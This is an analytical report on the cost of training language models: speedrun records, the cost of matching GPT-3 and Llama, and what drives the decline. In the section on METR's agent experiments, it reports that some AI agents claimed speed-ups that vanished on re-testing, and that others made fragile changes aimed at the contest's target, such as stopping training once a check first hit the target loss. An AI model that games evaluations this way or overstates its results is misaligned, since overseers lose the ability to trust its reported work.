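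The ratings of how non-obvious the ideas were show a similar pattern. "Shallow" changes, such as updating a library or adjusting a setting, and "moderate" ones, which need some expertise, together made training about 21 times faster. The "deep" ideas and the "breakthroughs", which is where METR put Muon, contributed a further factor of only about 1.5.

These shares depend partly on the order in which the ideas arrived, because METR credits each record only with the time it saved when it was set. They also depend on the starting point. Llm.c closely reproduced a 2019 design, and contestants spent the first eight months adding methods that other developers already used. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. The 31-fold figure therefore overstates how much the contest added to the field's knowledge, and the factor of 1.6 is a better estimate.

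New ideas are also expensive to find. In July 2026 METR estimated that contestants had spent about 1,650 hours, worth around $250,000 at $150 an hour. Up to about the 19th record, each 1% speed-up cost roughly $200 of labour. After that it cost about $2,500, or 16 hours, and the cost stayed surprisingly stable while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5.

METR based the later figure on interviews with two leading contestants and on an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record. The contestants remembered spending about 140 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%. The AI's estimates matched the contestants' memories poorly, and METR calls its figure highly uncertain. The figure also leaves out the work behind any published papers that inspired the records. Both contestants had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records, and one said ideas were the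 bottleneck. They spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

### What AI agents have added

Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person. Hiverge's system changed how the GPUs share the work and adjusted the skip connections. Intology's Locus merged several steps of the loss calculation into one, and Aster Lab's Aster improved how the program reads memory. Dualverse AI's Station changed the learning-rate schedule and trained on shorter sequences at first. Station also found that the compiled code had been ignoring the setting for the attention window, a bug that people had missed for months.

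METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, but it found recent human records similar. It also doesn't know how much the human co-authors steered the systems, how many attempts failed, or what they cost.

To measure cost directly, METR ran six AI models as agents on the record of March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for the models and GPUs. It then compared each agent's progress with the $2,500 that people needed for each 1% of progress. METR calls the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same gain the agent's "expenditure horizon". The agent achieves more than a person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. For example, a horizon of $3,300 means that the agent gained about 1.3% when it spent that amount.

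| Agent | Speed-up after re-testing | Horizon if 1% costs people $1,000 | Horizon at $2,500 | Horizon at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

The speed-ups, equal to one or two human records, are more informative than the dollar figures because the horizon depends heavily on the assumed price of human work. The two weakest agents, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, reported progress that disappeared when METR re-ran their programs. GPUs made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better setup would cut the cost but add little to the final speed.

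Some of the agents' changes were fragile. One agent stopped training the first time a check showed the loss had reached the target, and another froze part of the model once the loss came within 0.001 of it. The contest's maintainer would have rejected both changes, and estimated that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth keeping. He described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", though he liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads training text.

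Prime Intellect gave agents much more computing power, on a separate track of the contest that keeps the model and data fixed and counts training steps instead of seconds. For two weeks, Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) searched for better optimizers and settings. They made about 10,000 runs, using 14,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H200 chips, according to *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. At $3 per GPU-hour, the computing would have cost $42,000.

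People intervened about 100 times, and the agents relied on methods that contestants had recently posted. When Prime Intellect required the agents to try only new ideas, they failed to improve on the baseline.

In August 2026 Prime Intellect published a test of 18 newer and older models, this time without internet access. The models started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, when the best human claim was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in under nine days on eight H200s, which closed 82% of the gap. Opus 4.8 closed 39% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%. METR's July estimate is based on Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so it probably understates what the best agents could do by August.

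The August result is still a weaker achievement than a new record, because the models mostly regained speedups that people had already achieved. Prime Intellect judged that none of them produced a fundamentally new method. They may also have learned some of the techniques from their training data. METR found such contamination when it started agents from an old five-minute record.

Agents have made larger gains on code that people have worked on less. Karpathy's agents gained 11% on nanochat when the project was only five months old. On the speedrun, Recursive gained 2.2 seconds, or about 2.8%, which is roughly twice what METR's agents gained from a slower starting record.

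### Which ideas work at larger scale

Muon is the clearest success. METR reports that the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, adopted it. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, thousands of times more than the contest's model. The developers' adoption of Muon shows that they found it useful, but not how much compute it saved them.

The contest's second track gives a better idea of how much of the gain survives at a moderately larger size. It is based on GPT-2 Medium, which has about 350 million parameters, and has a lower target loss of 2.92. In January 2025 Jordan scaled up the small track's methods and cut the larger run from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes, a factor of 12, compared with a factor of 15 on the small track at the time.

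Jordan had also scaled the October 2024 version up to 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, for $233, while Karpathy's llm.c run would have cost $576. That made it 2.5 times cheaper, compared with a speedup of about 3.5 times over the baseline on the small model. Both comparisons suggest that much of the gain carries over to a model about ten times larger, but that some is lost. They don't show what happens at a thousand times the size.

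Jordan expects some of the methods to fail at scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network. He gives the example of the logit softcap, which squeezes the model's output scores into a fixed range. Lowering the limit from 30 to 15 cut the small model's training time from 3.57 to 3.4 minutes. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a LessWrong post on the contest, briefly criticizes the speedrun more broadly for missing effects that depend on scale and for benchmark hacking.

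Other savings depend on the hardware. Training with 8-bit numbers works only on NVIDIA's Hopper chips, which include the H100, according to the nanochat documentation hosted by Mintlify. Compile time can also cancel out a saving. The Yale students tried starting with short sequences and lengthening them in stages. This made each step faster, but the program had to recompile whenever the length changed, and the three recompilations took longer than the time saved. A few recompilations would hardly matter in a run lasting weeks.

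The last group of tricks depends on the contest's fixed target, a loss of 3.28. djdumpling found that the final 200 steps almost entirely determine whether a run reaches it, and that contestants had tuned those steps by hand, so any new schedule started at a disadvantage. A developer training a large model has no exact loss to reach, so gains little from a schedule tuned to beat 3.28 by 0.001.

The contest run is also too short to test some methods fairly. The Yale students tried several newer optimizers that average over a long stretch of training, and all of them did worse than the existing recipe. But one of them averages over tens of thousands of steps, and the whole contest run lasts under 1,500. These optimizers might still help in a run long enough for the averages to build up.

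## What does it cost to match GPT-3?

Matching GPT-3 costs far more than matching GPT-2. OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, which took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, about 8,000 times the compute of Karpathy's first record run. Renting the chips in 2020 would have cost around $5 million. At 2026 prices, a developer can train a model with about the same predicted loss for $230,000 to $400,000. Matching GPT-3's score on one well-known exam costs about $24,000.

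It is harder to check whether a model matches GPT-3 than whether it matches GPT-2, because OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights and comparisons rely on scores that OpenAI and others published. OpenAI did not release the training text either. Chuan Li reports in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* that about 180 billion of the training tokens came from filtered Common Crawl pages, and most of the rest came from a second web collection and two collections of books. Anyone trying to match GPT-3 can copy the model's size and the amount of text, but has to find different text.

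### What the run cost in 2020

OpenAI has not said what it paid to train GPT-3. Soon after the GPT-3 paper appeared, Chuan Li of Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, estimated the cost at $4.6 million. He assumed that a V100, the NVIDIA chip OpenAI used, would perform 28 trillion operations a second. At that speed, a single chip would need 355 years to train the model. He multiplied that time by Lambda's price of $1.50 per V100-hour.

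Li guessed the speed by doubling the V100's rated speed for 32-bit numbers, although the chip also has circuits for matrix arithmetic that are rated at 112 trillion operations a second. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), a study of the energy that large models use, later reported OpenAI's measurement that each V100 ran at 24.6 trillion operations a second while training GPT-3, or 22% of the matrix circuits' rated speed. The run therefore took about 3.5 million GPU-hours, which would have cost $5.3 million at Li's rental price. That was the lowest price he could find, so a customer without a long-term contract might have paid twice as much.

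Electricity added little, about $130,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The same study gives 330 watts per chip and a further 10% for cooling and other overheads, for a total of about 1.3 million kilowatt-hours.

Renting is the wrong comparison for a developer that owns its chips or has a private deal with a cloud company, as OpenAI had with Microsoft. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated what the hardware costs its owner. They assume that chips lose about 28% of their value each year as better ones come out, and they charge a training run for the value lost while it lasts:

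hourly cost ≈ value of the chip × 0.32 ÷ 8,760

The chip's value includes its share of the server and the network, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. By this method, a chip worth $20,000 costs its owner about 74 cents an hour, plus electricity.

Cottier and colleagues put GPT-3's hardware cost at about $4 million for the model's whole development, including experiments and failed attempts. They assume that development as a whole takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final run. Dividing by 2.2, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, gives about $1.8 million for the final run. The rental estimate is three times as high, whereas they found that rental prices give figures about twice as high on average.

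Naveen Rao, then chief executive of MosaicML, gave a larger figure in 2023, telling VentureBeat that GPT-3 had cost "tens of millions of dollars" to train. The article gives no source for the figure. Rao may have included the cost of experiments and staff, but he was also promoting a cheaper model at the time.

### MosaicML's 2022 projection

In September 2022 MosaicML asked people on Twitter and LinkedIn to guess the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3. About 80% guessed more than $500,000, and about 60% guessed more than $1 million. Venigalla and Li then published a figure of about $450,000.

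They measured the training speed but predicted the model's quality. To measure speed, they ran their training code on 256 NVIDIA A100 chips, the generation after the V100, and regularly saw utilisation above 40%. The A100 is rated at 312 trillion operations a second, so at 40% utilisation their recipe of 30 billion parameters and 610 billion tokens takes about 244,000 GPU-hours, or 40 days on 256 chips. Their price therefore works out to about $1.84 per GPU-hour.

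The predicted losses of 2.071 for the MosaicML recipe and 2.078 for GPT-3's came from the Chinchilla equation and are hard to reproduce. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues printed give 2.007 for MosaicML and 2.002 for GPT-3, which puts GPT-3 slightly ahead. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues also puts GPT-3 ahead, by about 0.02.

Even a gap of 0.02 takes a lot of compute to close. According to the refitted equation, the way to match GPT-3's loss with the least compute is to train a model of about 41 billion parameters on about 780 billion tokens. That takes 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, 40% less than GPT-3 used, whereas Venigalla and Li claimed a saving of 65%. The equation probably can't predict losses to within 0.02, since Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to smaller models and different text, so the true saving could be anywhere in that region.

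### How MPT-30B turned out

MosaicML, since bought by Databricks, finished its 30-billion-parameter model, MPT-30B, in June 2023. Databricks' *MPT-30B*, the model's announcement, reports that it beat GPT-3 on six of nine tests. MosaicML released the weights under a licence that allows commercial use. It trained the model on ten public text collections with its own published code, so the model was a fair test of what open data and code could achieve.

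| | GPT-3 (2020) | Projection (2022) | MPT-30B (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 610 billion | 1,050 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.7 | 20 | 35 |
| Compute (FLOP) | 3.14 × 10²³ | 1.10 × 10²³ | 1.89 × 10²³ |
| Loss predicted by the refitted equation | 2.01 | 2.03 | 2.01 |
| Cost | $4.6–5.3 million (rental estimates) | $450,000 | $700,000 (Rao's figure) |

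The model cost more than the projection mainly because MosaicML trained it on 72% more text. It did this partly to make the model cheaper to use. ZenML's *Training and Deploying MPT*, a summary of a talk about the project, explains that MosaicML had earlier trained models that were expensive to host, so it came to prefer smaller models trained on more text than the compute-optimal amount. The last 50 billion tokens were also meant to teach the model to handle passages of 8,000 tokens, four times the length it had seen until then.

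The extra text may also have been necessary. According to the refitted equation, MPT-30B would have been slightly worse than GPT-3 with 610 billion tokens, and matches it with 1,050 billion. Its 1.89 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute is almost exactly the minimum that the equation gives for matching GPT-3. A model trained with the projected recipe might have matched GPT-3 on some of the nine tests, but MosaicML did not publish scores for such a model.

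The $700,000 figure Rao gave VentureBeat doesn't quite fit the way MosaicML trained MPT-30B. The company processed the first trillion tokens on A100s at an average utilisation of just over 46%, which takes about 348,000 GPU-hours. Its list prices in June 2023 were $2.50 per A100-hour and $5 per H100-hour, according to AIwire's *MosaicML Releases Open-Source MPT-30B LLMs* (2023), so a customer would have paid about $870,000. The final 50 billion tokens, on H100s, would have added about $36,000.

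Training on the first trillion tokens with H100s instead, at the 35% utilisation MosaicML reached on them, would have cost about $720,000, which is close to Rao's figure. He may have been quoting the price of repeating the run on the newer chips, or MosaicML may have paid less than it charged its customers. The actual run cost about $900,000 at list prices, twice the projection. Most of the increase came from the extra text, and the rest from a higher hourly rate that better utilisation only partly offset.

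MosaicML's press release, published on AIwire, says the model cost "orders of magnitude" less than estimates for GPT-3. But Rao's figure of $700,000 is about one-seventh of the rental estimates of $4.6 million and $5.3 million.

### The price in 2026

The best current rental rate is still $3 per H100-hour, the rate for the $73 run that Willison reported in January 2026. At that rate and 40% utilisation, MosaicML's 2022 recipe takes about 77,000 GPU-hours and costs $231,000, about half of the original projection. ZenML's summary gives a similar figure of about 3,000 H100-days (72,000 GPU-hours) for 30 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens. The cost rises to $264,000 at the 35% utilisation MosaicML achieved on its first H100s, and to $441,000 at the 21% that some larger projects report.

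A developer who only wants GPT-3's test scores can spend much less. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, and the best DataComp-LM model with about 7 billion parameters and 280 billion training tokens scored 44%. A training run of that size takes 1.16 × 10²² FLOP, about a 27th of GPT-3's compute.

| What the model matches | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | H100-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
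| GPT-3's original recipe | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | 220,000 | $661,000 |
| GPT-3's predicted loss and six of nine tests (MPT-30B) | 30 billion | 1,050 billion | 1.89 × 10²³ | 133,000 | $398,000 |
| Roughly GPT-3's predicted loss (2022 projection) | 30 billion | 610 billion | 1.10 × 10²³ | 77,000 | $231,000 |
| GPT-3's MMLU score (DataComp-LM) | 6.9 billion | 280 billion | 1.16 × 10²² | 8,100 | $24,000 |

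All four costs assume 40% utilisation and cover only the final run. At the same rental rate on the same chips, the DataComp-LM model costs about nine and a half times less than the 2022 recipe, entirely because it needs less compute to reach the target. A later model with better training text or methods may well be cheaper, because the DataComp-LM result dates from 2024 and predates most of nanochat's improvements.

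People sometimes quote much lower prices for "GPT-3" because OpenAI trained eight models under that name, the smallest with 125 million parameters. In May 2024, Karpathy estimated that the version with 350 million parameters would cost about $2,000 to train (Willison, 2024). He had just trained the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens for $20. The 350-million version has 2.8 times as many parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 30 times as much text. Multiplying $20 by both factors gives about $1,700. The model that made GPT-3 famous, whose scores people use for comparison, has 500 times as many parameters as the 350-million version.

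### Can the test scores be trusted?

A cheap model could match GPT-3's scores without matching its abilities if its training text contained the test questions. The tests from GPT-3's paper have been on the web since 2020 or earlier, so copies have had more time to end up in text collected later.

As Chuan Li describes it, OpenAI checked GPT-3 for this problem by making a "clean" copy of each test, without any question that shared a run of 13 words with the training text. GPT-3's scores barely changed on most of the clean tests, though OpenAI flagged a few where they did. This gives some assurance that the scores are genuine. The Databricks announcement reports no such check for MPT-30B. It also copies GPT-3's scores from the 2020 paper, so small differences in how the two teams set up the tests could have affected the result.

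The announcement also compares the models only in the zero-shot setting, where the model gets a question without any worked examples. OpenAI's paper emphasised how much GPT-3 could learn from a few dozen examples placed before the question. Winning six of nine zero-shot tests is decent evidence of a match, but those tests don't measure the ability GPT-3 was best known for.

Searching for shared runs of words wouldn't detect training text that resembles the test without copying it. Such text can raise scores considerably. Mixing instructions into Gamayun's pretraining text was enough to lift the 1.5-billion-parameter model to exactly GPT-3's MMLU score. Some of that gain may be real knowledge, but part may come from learning the test's format, as nanochat probably did during chat tuning.

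The DataComp-LM result has a similar weakness, because the models' MMLU scores depended heavily on how the researchers filtered the text. A filter may raise the score by keeping more informative pages or by favouring pages that look like exam material, and the score alone doesn't show which.

The scaling equation suggests that the 7-billion-parameter model is weaker than GPT-3 in other ways. With the refitted constants, it predicts a loss of 2.13 for 6.9 billion parameters and 280 billion tokens, against 2.01 for GPT-3. Closing that gap takes about 16 times as much compute. The equation ignores improvements in training text, so it may underrate the newer model. Still, with a 25th of GPT-3's parameters, the newer model has far less room to store facts and would probably do worse on questions about obscure people, places and events.

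A fairer test would use questions written after both models' training text was collected. Outsiders can test the DataComp-LM model on such questions, but they can't run GPT-3 without OpenAI's help. Until someone makes that comparison, the $24,000 is best read as the cost of matching GPT-3's MMLU score. The $231,000 and $398,000 are safer estimates of the cost of matching its general ability, because they are based on the compute needed to reach a predicted loss, so leaked test questions can't lower them.

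## What does it cost to match a Llama model with open data and code?

Llama is the family of language models that Meta has released since February 2023. Meta publishes both the weights and the number of GPU-hours used in training, so Llama is a better basis for comparison than GPT-3.

The cheapest matches come from fully open models, whose developers release the weights, training data and training code. In 2024, a model trained with a fully open recipe beat Llama 2 7B on MMLU using about $22,000 of computing. Meta's run would cost about $227,000 at the same rental rate. A longer run on the same data came within three points of Llama 3 8B for about $206,000, compared with $3.9 million for Meta's run. There is much less evidence for models with 65 billion parameters or more.

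### What Meta's own runs cost

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril et al., 2023) gives the GPU-hours for Meta's first generation of models, and *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) gives them for the second. Meta trained both generations on NVIDIA A100 chips. The GPU-hours for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, all on H100s, come from Meta's model cards.

The costs below are based on $3 per H100-hour. Databricks found that an H100 trained MPT-30B 2.44 times as fast as an A100, so an A100-hour is priced at $1.23.

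| Model | Tokens | Chip | GPU-hours | Cost | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 1.0 trillion | A100 | 82,432 | $101,000 | 43% |
| LLaMA 13B | 1.0 trillion | A100 | 135,168 | $166,000 | 51% |
| LLaMA 33B | 1.4 trillion | A100 | 530,432 | $652,000 | 46% |
| LLaMA 65B | 1.4 trillion | A100 | 1,022,362 | $1.26 million | 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.0 trillion | A100 | 184,320 | $227,000 | 41% |
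| Llama 2 13B | 2.0 trillion | A100 | 368,640 | $453,000 | 38% |
| Llama 2 34B | 2.0 trillion | A100 | 1,038,336 | $1.28 million | 35% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 trillion | A100 | 1,720,320 | $2.12 million | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | H100 | 1.3 million | $3.9 million | 16% |
| Llama 3 70B | 15 trillion | H100 | 6.4 million | $19.2 million | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 trillion | H100 | 1.46 million | $4.4 million | 14% |
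| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 trillion | H100 | 7.0 million | $21.0 million | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 trillion | H100 | 30.84 million | $92.5 million | 35% |

The A100 costs depend on the assumed speed ratio between the H100 and the A100. The ratio used here is 2.44, which Databricks measured when the H100's software was still immature. The H100's rated speed is 3.2 times the A100's, and using that ratio instead would lower every A100 cost by about a quarter.

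I calculated the utilisation column using the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token and Meta's rounded token counts, so its accuracy depends on both.

Touvron and colleagues say that the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA processed about 380 tokens a second on each of 2,048 chips. At that speed, training on 1.4 trillion tokens takes 20.8 days, or 1,022,362 chip-hours, which is exactly the figure in the table. Meta probably calculated that figure from the training speed, in which case it leaves out any time lost to crashes and restarts.

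The Llama 3 8B figure is odd in the other direction, because 16% utilisation means Meta used far more chip time than the model needed. Meta said when it announced Llama 3 that its most efficient setup exceeded 400 trillion operations a second per chip on 16,000 H100s, about 40% of the rated speed. At 40%, Llama 3 8B would have taken about 506,000 chip-hours and cost $1.5 million instead of $3.9 million. The reported hours may include restarts and idle time.

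Llama 3.1 8B and 70B took 12% and 9% more hours than their Llama 3 counterparts. The Llama 3 card gives hours for "pretraining" and the Llama 3.1 card for "training", so the Llama 3.1 figures may also include some tuning.

Llama 3 8B, Meta's smallest model in April 2024, cost almost 40 times as much to train as Llama 1 7B, its smallest in February 2023, though it was only slightly larger. Meta spent the extra money training on 15 times as much text, and the MMLU score rose from 35% to 67%. A claim to have matched "a 7B Llama" therefore means little unless it's clear which generation is meant.

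*The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) quotes Meta's figures of 5.0 million H100-hours for Llama 4 Scout and 2.38 million for Llama 4 Maverick. At $3 an hour, that is $15 million and $7.1 million, both well below the cost of Llama 3.1 405B.

Training LLaMA 13B cost $166,000 by the table's figures, less than the $231,000 for MosaicML's 2022 recipe, and it offers another price for GPT-3's abilities. The model beat GPT-3 on most of the tests that Touvron and colleagues ran, including MMLU (46.9% against 43.9%), though it trailed slightly on two tests of common sense. But an outsider can't simply repeat Meta's run, because Meta never released the training text.

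### What Meta kept back

Meta has disclosed less about its training data over time. For the first LLaMA, Touvron and colleagues listed every source and its share of the training text. Filtered Common Crawl pages made up 67% and C4, another public web collection, made up 15%. The rest was code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, and Stack Exchange questions and answers. They also described their filters, such as a classifier that kept pages similar to those Wikipedia cites.

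The LLaMA paper described the model's training data in enough detail for others to try to copy it. The company Together built RedPajama, a public dataset meant to imitate LLaMA's. Meta described Llama 2's data only as a new mix of publicly available sources with nothing from its own products, and the Llama 3 model card is about as brief.

Developers who accept the Llama 3 licence also may not use the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model, unless that model is derived from Llama 3. Anyone who wants an equivalent model without those conditions has to pay for pretraining.

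### MPT-7B, the first open match

MosaicML released MPT-7B in May 2023, about three months after LLaMA. It trained the model on 1 trillion tokens from ten open text collections, including parts of RedPajama, and published the training code. According to Databricks' *Introducing MPT-7B*, the run took 9.5 days on 440 A100s and cost about $200,000. It used 100,320 GPU-hours, which MosaicML priced at $2 each.

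At $1.23 per A100-hour, training MPT-7B would cost $123,000, compared with $101,000 for LLaMA 7B. MPT-7B has as many parameters as LLaMA 7B and was trained on as many tokens, so it needed the same compute. MosaicML added a recipe that others could follow and a licence that allowed commercial use, which the first LLaMA's did not.

MosaicML counted the time for the whole job, including evaluation and restarts, which may account for the extra hours. Four pieces of hardware failed during the run, and the software replaced them and resumed without human help.

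MosaicML compared the models on 12 tests using its own testing program, without giving either model any worked examples. Each model scored higher on six. One of the tests was a set of Jeopardy questions that MosaicML had compiled.

Meta's results two months later were less flattering. Touvron and colleagues, in the Llama 2 paper, tested both models in Meta's own program:

| Test group | MPT-7B | LLaMA 7B |
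|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 20.5 | 14.1 |
| Common sense | 57.4 | 60.8 |
| World knowledge | 41.0 | 46.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| Mathematics | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| MMLU | 26.8 | 35.1 |

Meta had a competing model to promote, but for MPT it used the better of its own result and any published one, which should have favoured MosaicML. MPT-7B's MMLU score is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The two sets of results are compatible because the models score nearly the same on many of the easier tests but clearly differ on MMLU. MPT-7B probably leads in code because code made up 10% of its training mix, against 4.5% of LLaMA's.

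I would therefore call MPT-7B a match for LLaMA 7B on common sense and reading, and a clear miss on exam knowledge.

The larger MPT-30B also fell short. Databricks described LLaMA 33B as slightly better on text and attributed this to Meta's 1.44 times larger compute budget. In Meta's tests, MPT-30B scored 46.9% on MMLU, against 57.8% for LLaMA 33B. That was the same score as LLaMA 13B, which Meta had trained with less than half the compute used for MPT-30B.

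### DataComp-LM and the price of a 7B model

Li and colleagues came much closer in 2024 by improving the training text. They trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens from DCLM-Baseline, their filtered set of 3.8 trillion tokens. It scored 64% on MMLU, against 66% for Llama 3 8B and 63% for Mistral 7B. MAP-Neo, the best earlier model trained on open data, had scored 6.6 points lower with about 1.7 times the compute. Averaged over their 53 tests, the DCLM-Baseline model performed about as well as Llama 3 8B.

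Another 7B model, trained on only 280 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, scored about 50% on MMLU, five points above Llama 2 7B. Because it clearly beat Llama 2 7B, the two models make the best pair for estimating the cost of matching a Llama model.

Training Llama 2 7B took 8.4 × 10²² FLOP (6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion). Meta's 184,320 A100-hours are equivalent to about 75,500 H100-hours (184,320 ÷ 2.44), which cost $227,000 at $3 per H100-hour. For the open model, Li and colleagues estimate 7,300 H100-hours for 276 billion tokens, or $21,900 at the same price. The table shows the same calculation for the longer run and Llama 3 8B.

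| | Llama 2 7B | DataComp-LM, short run | Llama 3 8B | DataComp-LM, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2 trillion | 276 billion | 15 trillion | 2.6 trillion |
| Compute (FLOP) | 8.4 × 10²² | 1.14 × 10²² | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.08 × 10²³ |
| H100-hours | 75,500 | 7,300 | 1.3 million | 69,000 |
| Cost | $227,000 | $22,000 | $3.9 million | $206,000 |
| MMLU | 45% | About 50% | 67% | 64% |

The 69,000 hours are an extrapolation from the short run. The model is the same size, so each token should take the same time, and the hours should grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

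The dollar savings are larger than the savings in compute. The short run costs about a tenth as much as Llama 2 7B, and the long run costs a nineteenth as much as Llama 3 8B, but each uses about a seventh of the compute. The difference comes from utilisation, which is about 44% in Li and colleagues' estimate and 16% in Meta's reported hours for Llama 3 8B. If both ran at 40%, Llama 3 8B would cost $1.5 million and the long run $227,000. A seven-fold saving is therefore the fairer figure for both runs, and most of it comes from better-filtered text.

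Later fully open projects, including the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 2, have built on the DataComp-LM benchmark or its filtering methods, so the cheapest match for Llama 3 8B may now cost less than $206,000.

### How far an MMLU match goes

On MMLU alone, the model from the long DataComp-LM run also matches LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.4% and cost $1.26 million. As in the comparison with GPT-3, though, the smaller model probably stores far fewer facts.

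In Meta's own evaluations, Llama 3 8B beats Llama 2 13B by 13 points on MMLU but trails it by one point on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall (78.5% against 79.6%). Llama 2 70B leads Llama 3 8B by only three points on MMLU but by nine on TriviaQA. More and better training text has greatly raised small models' exam scores, but factual recall still depends heavily on model size.

The comparison between DataComp-LM's model and Llama 3 8B is safer, because the two models are nearly the same size and the paper compares them on a broad set of tests. A gap of two or three points on MMLU is not much larger than measurement noise. Meta has published MMLU scores of both 54.8% and 53.8% for the same model, Llama 2 13B.

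### Small models are an expensive way to reach a score

Meta trained its small models well past the compute-optimal amount of text to keep running costs down. Touvron and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after 1 trillion tokens, although the compute-optimal amount under the Chinchilla rule is about 140 billion. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on even more text, almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. It acknowledges that larger models can reach the same performance with less training compute.

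The refitted equation of Besiroglu and colleagues predicts a loss of 2.02 for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. It predicts that the same loss could be reached with the least compute by training about 34 billion parameters on about 640 billion tokens, which would take 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 7.2 × 10²³. At 40% utilisation, that would cost about $275,000, even without better training text. This result is only approximate because it extrapolates well beyond the models used to fit the equation.

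The larger model is a better value for a buyer who will run few queries, so estimates that assume a model the size of Llama 3 8B overstate the cost of matching its abilities.

### Larger models

K2 Diamond, a fully open model from the LLM360 project, has 65 billion parameters, about the same as the largest LLaMA. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that pretraining emitted 165.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide at 0.385 tonnes per megawatt-hour, so it used about 431 megawatt-hours. Each A100 drew about 0.34 kilowatts, and the project's figures for fine-tuning imply another 10% for the data centre. That gives about 1.15 million A100-hours, or $1.4 million at $1.23 per hour, close to the $1.26 million for LLaMA 65B.

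K2's developers also encountered loss spikes, sudden jumps in the loss that can force a team to repeat part of the training. The spikes added 30% to the emissions, which brings the total to about 1.5 million A100-hours and $1.8 million. MosaicML reported no spikes for MPT-7B, which it credits to changes to the model's design and optimizer. Developers planning a large run should probably budget for spikes.

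Llama 3.1 405B is much harder to match. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, about 350 times as much as the long DataComp-LM run. Training took 30.84 million H100-hours, about 65 times what K2's pretraining would take on the same chips. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used up to 16,000 H100s at once. Even with all of them running nonstop, training would have taken 80 days. Renting that many at $3 per H100-hour would cost $48,000 an hour.

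None of the fully open models above comes close to that scale, and the one with the highest MMLU score is 15 points behind Llama 3 70B and further behind the 405B model. They don't show whether a newer project has matched Llama 3.1 405B, but they can be used to estimate what a match would cost. At 40% utilisation, repeating Meta's compute would take about 27 million H100-hours and cost $80 million. If better text gave the same seven-fold saving at that size, the cost would fall to about $11 million.

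Training on a seventh of the text may not work as well for Llama 3.1 405B. The small Llama models had so much text that they could lose most of it without much harm, so the better text only had to make up a small difference. Llama 3.1 405B had 39 tokens per parameter, which is close to the compute-optimal split. By the refitted equation, choosing a different model size would have saved only about 6%. The equation also predicts that cutting its text to a seventh would do as much damage as cutting a well-planned compute budget to a seventh. For Llama 3 8B, the same cut would do as much damage as losing a little over half of the budget.

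The supply of good text could also be a constraint. Meta used 15.6 trillion tokens, about as many as FineWeb contains and four times as many as DCLM-Baseline. A developer could repeat text or filter more of the raw DataComp-LM pool, but would have to test whether the quality held up.

The cost of matching a 2026 frontier base model is even harder to estimate, because developers seldom publish the compute they used or their models' scores before tuning. At $3 an hour and 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $210 million before any savings from better training text or methods.

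## How much of the fall comes from chips, algorithms and data?

By the cost formula, a training run gets cheaper when a dollar rents more rated chip speed, when the run needs fewer operations, or when it achieves a larger share of the rated speed. Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates these effects for GPT-2 by comparing OpenAI's 2019 run, which cost $43,000 to $50,000, with Karpathy's $672 run of July 2024. Measured from $50,000, the cost fell 74-fold. Gundlach attributes a factor of about 11 to cheaper chip speed and about 3 to fewer operations, which leaves a factor of about 2.25 unexplained.

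His chip factor is about twice too high, because it uses a speed that the H100 can't reach in ordinary pretraining. The corrected chip factor is about 5.5, and the unexplained part grows to about 4.5.

### Checking the chip factor

Gundlach measures chip progress by rated speed per dollar of hourly rent. In 2019 Google charged $8 an hour for a TPU v3 device with a rated speed of 420 trillion operations a second. For 2024 he uses the H100's 1,979 trillion and Lambda's price of $3.44 an hour:

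1,979 ÷ 3.44 = 575

420 ÷ 8 = 52.5

575 ÷ 52.5 = 11

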